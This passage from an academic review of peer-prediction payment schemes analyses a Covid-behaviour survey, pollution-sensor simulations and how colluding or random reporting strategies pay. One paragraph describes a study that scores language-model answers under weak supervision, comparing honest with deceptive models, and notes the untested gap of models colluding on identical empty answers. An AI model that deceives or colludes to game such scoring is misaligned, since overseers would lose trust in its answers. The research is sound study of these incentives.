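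The second experiment gave people such a reason. In October and November 2020, Baillon and colleagues asked students in the UK whether they had recently been in situations that went against Covid-19 guidance, such as standing less than two metres from someone in a queue. A small survey provided the first shares of "true" answers to announce, and 642 other students took part over the next two weeks. Some received flat pay, some received the same but also saw the previous shares, and some bet on whether more or fewer people would say "true" than before.

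For statements that something had happened "at least once", students who bet were about 10 percentage points more likely to say "true" than students with flat pay in the first week, and 8 to 9 points more likely in the second. Showing the previous shares without the bets had no significant effect. Betting made no difference for statements that said "at least twice". Baillon and colleagues suggest that admitting to repeated breaches was more embarrassing, so the payments may have been too small to outweigh the discomfort.

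Nobody could check these answers, so the higher numbers do not prove that people were more honest. In the first week, the announced shares came from a survey without bets, so a student who expected the bets to make others more candid had reason to say "true" whatever she had done. Baillon and colleagues dropped versions about more frequent breaches partly because a few extra "true" answers could easily have beaten the very low announced shares. In the second week, the announced shares came from people who had already been betting, so this is a less likely explanation for the effect that remained. The researchers also used response times as a sign of effort, but found no consistent effect.

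### Scripted strategies for pollution sensors

Radanovic and colleagues tested PTSC on hourly concentrations of nitrogen dioxide at 116 places in Strasbourg over four weeks. Some figures came from measurements and others from a physical model of the city's air. The researchers treated each place as a sensor and sorted the concentrations into low, medium, high and extra high. For each sensor and hour, they measured R across the other sensors and compared the sensor with a nearby peer, using a multiplier of 10.

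They calculated the average pay of each sensor under five strategies. In the partial collusion, sensors reported "low" for both low and medium levels, and "high" for the other two. The table shows the mean over all sensors, the range that contains the middle half of them, and the highest-paid sensor:

| Strategy | Mean, fixed sensors | Middle half, fixed | Highest, fixed | Middle half, mobile | Highest, mobile |
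|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 6.78 | 2.70 to 7.81 | 59.97 | 5.67 to 7.66 | 12.94 |
| Partial collusion | 2.32 | 0.70 to 2.81 | 21.77 | 1.76 to 2.71 | 5.14 |
| All report "low" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One random, others honest | 0.02 | −1.43 to 0.17 | 26.78 | −0.70 to 0.39 | 3.71 |
| All random | 0.07 | −0.44 to 0.61 | 2.14 | −0.38 to 0.49 | 1.79 |

Honest reporting earned the most on average, as the theory predicts. Collusion on "low" earned zero by construction, so that row only illustrates the formula. The partial collusion is a more useful test because it combines answers that are linked in real pollution data.

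Fixed sensors differed far more in pay than mobile ones because some places regularly produce rare readings. Suppose 5% of sensors report "extra high" and 60% report "low". A match on "extra high" pays 10 × (1/0.05 − 1) = 190, and a match on "low" pays 6.7. A sensor beside a busy road may match its neighbour on "extra high" every hour, while one in a quiet suburb keeps matching on "low". In the mobile simulation, the researchers moved the sensors to random places every hour, so each sensor received both high and low payments. Honest sensors average the same pay in both cases because the same places generate the same payments and only the recipients change.

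For fixed sensors, these differences don't average out over time. An owner can earn more by choosing a good location, even if she is no more honest or careful than the others. She may not even need to measure anything. If the peer beside the busy road reads "extra high" 80% of the time, an owner who always reports that level earns 10 × (0.8 × 20 − 1) = 150 an hour on average. Even an owner who picks each level a quarter of the time earns at least 30, which shows how a fixed sensor with random reports could average 26.78.

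PTSC guarantees that guessing earns nothing only if the guess is unrelated to the sensor's location, but the owner of a fixed sensor knows its location. The simulation tested random reports but not the more tempting strategy of always reporting the usual local level. It also used the true readings to pair each sensor with a peer in the most similar nearby place. A real requester would have to judge similarity in some other way, perhaps from traffic or land use.

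Radanovic and Faltings (2015), in *Incentive Schemes for Participatory Sensing*, used the same data to test a logarithmic rule. For a report of x, the rule pays

log(share of x among nearby sensors / share of x across the city).

If 40% of nearby sensors and 20% of all sensors report "low", a report of "low" earns log 2, or 0.69. When each sensor had 15 neighbours, honest reporting earned 0.037 on average, the partial collusion earned 0.014, and unanimous reports of "low" earned nothing. A single sensor that reported at random among honest ones lost 0.876.

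But not every honest sensor gained. Their average rewards ranged from −1.153 to 0.291. The sensor with the lowest average often reported levels that were less common among its neighbours than across the city, so the rule penalised it for its unusual location. Because the rule uses a logarithm, this penalty is severe when hardly any neighbours agree.

Radanovic and Faltings also removed sensors to see how many the rule needs. The table gives the pay of the median sensor:

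| Sensors (neighbours used for each) | All honest | Partial collusion | All report "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (13) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 80 (11) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 60 (9) | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 40 (7) | −0.007 | −0.0003 | 0 |

With 40 sensors, both kinds of collusion paid slightly more than honesty. Reports from seven neighbours give only a rough estimate of how common each of the four levels is nearby. Colluders report only one or two levels, so random variation in the counts affects them less. A city that starts with a few dozen volunteers could therefore reward collusion until more people join.

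Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply a related idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They score an answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer. An answer unrelated to the question should not help. If all models always give the same answer, that answer is already predictable, so the score is zero. Larger models, which tend to give more informative answers, did score higher. The experiments compared honest models with deceptive ones and larger models with smaller ones, but did not test models that all give the same empty answer.

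### Whether people tried to coordinate

The counting, grading and peer-betting experiments did not invite people to coordinate against the rule. Faltings and colleagues expect, without testing it, that crowd workers would find such coordination difficult, but accept that they might manage it when a task has a single very unlikely answer. In their proposal for paying sensor owners with fixed weights, they consider collusion unlikely, again without a test, because the requester knows who sent each measurement.

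The EPFL students probably had the best opportunity to coordinate, since they were taking the same course, but those under PTSC had no reason to do so. Their tutorial included a question about what a student would earn if everyone reported "correct". The answer was half of what output agreement paid for a match, no more than a student could expect from guessing. Under output agreement, students would all have earned the full bonus by always reporting "correct". Their error rate of about 10% suggests that few did so, unless nearly all the work they graded was correct. If students rarely coordinated even when it paid, their honesty under PTSC is little evidence of how well the rule prevents coordination.

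Peer betting gave people more to gain. It cancels all payments if everyone gives the same answer, but not if nearly everyone does. If the announced shares for two boxes are 60% and 40%, and 90% of students pick the second box, each of those students gains 50p. If all students instead did the counting and answered honestly, each would gain about 8p on average, assuming the boxes have their expected contents. However, students who skipped the counting, as a group, picked each box about as often as the announced shares suggested, rather than favouring the box with the lower share.

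The "Trick or Treat" experiment comes closer to a test, because many groups settled on the slightly rarer sweet when a match on it paid more. Fixed popularity weights create the same incentive. The grading trial did not repeat this test with PTSC or examine whether students would coordinate on something visible in the work, such as code length.
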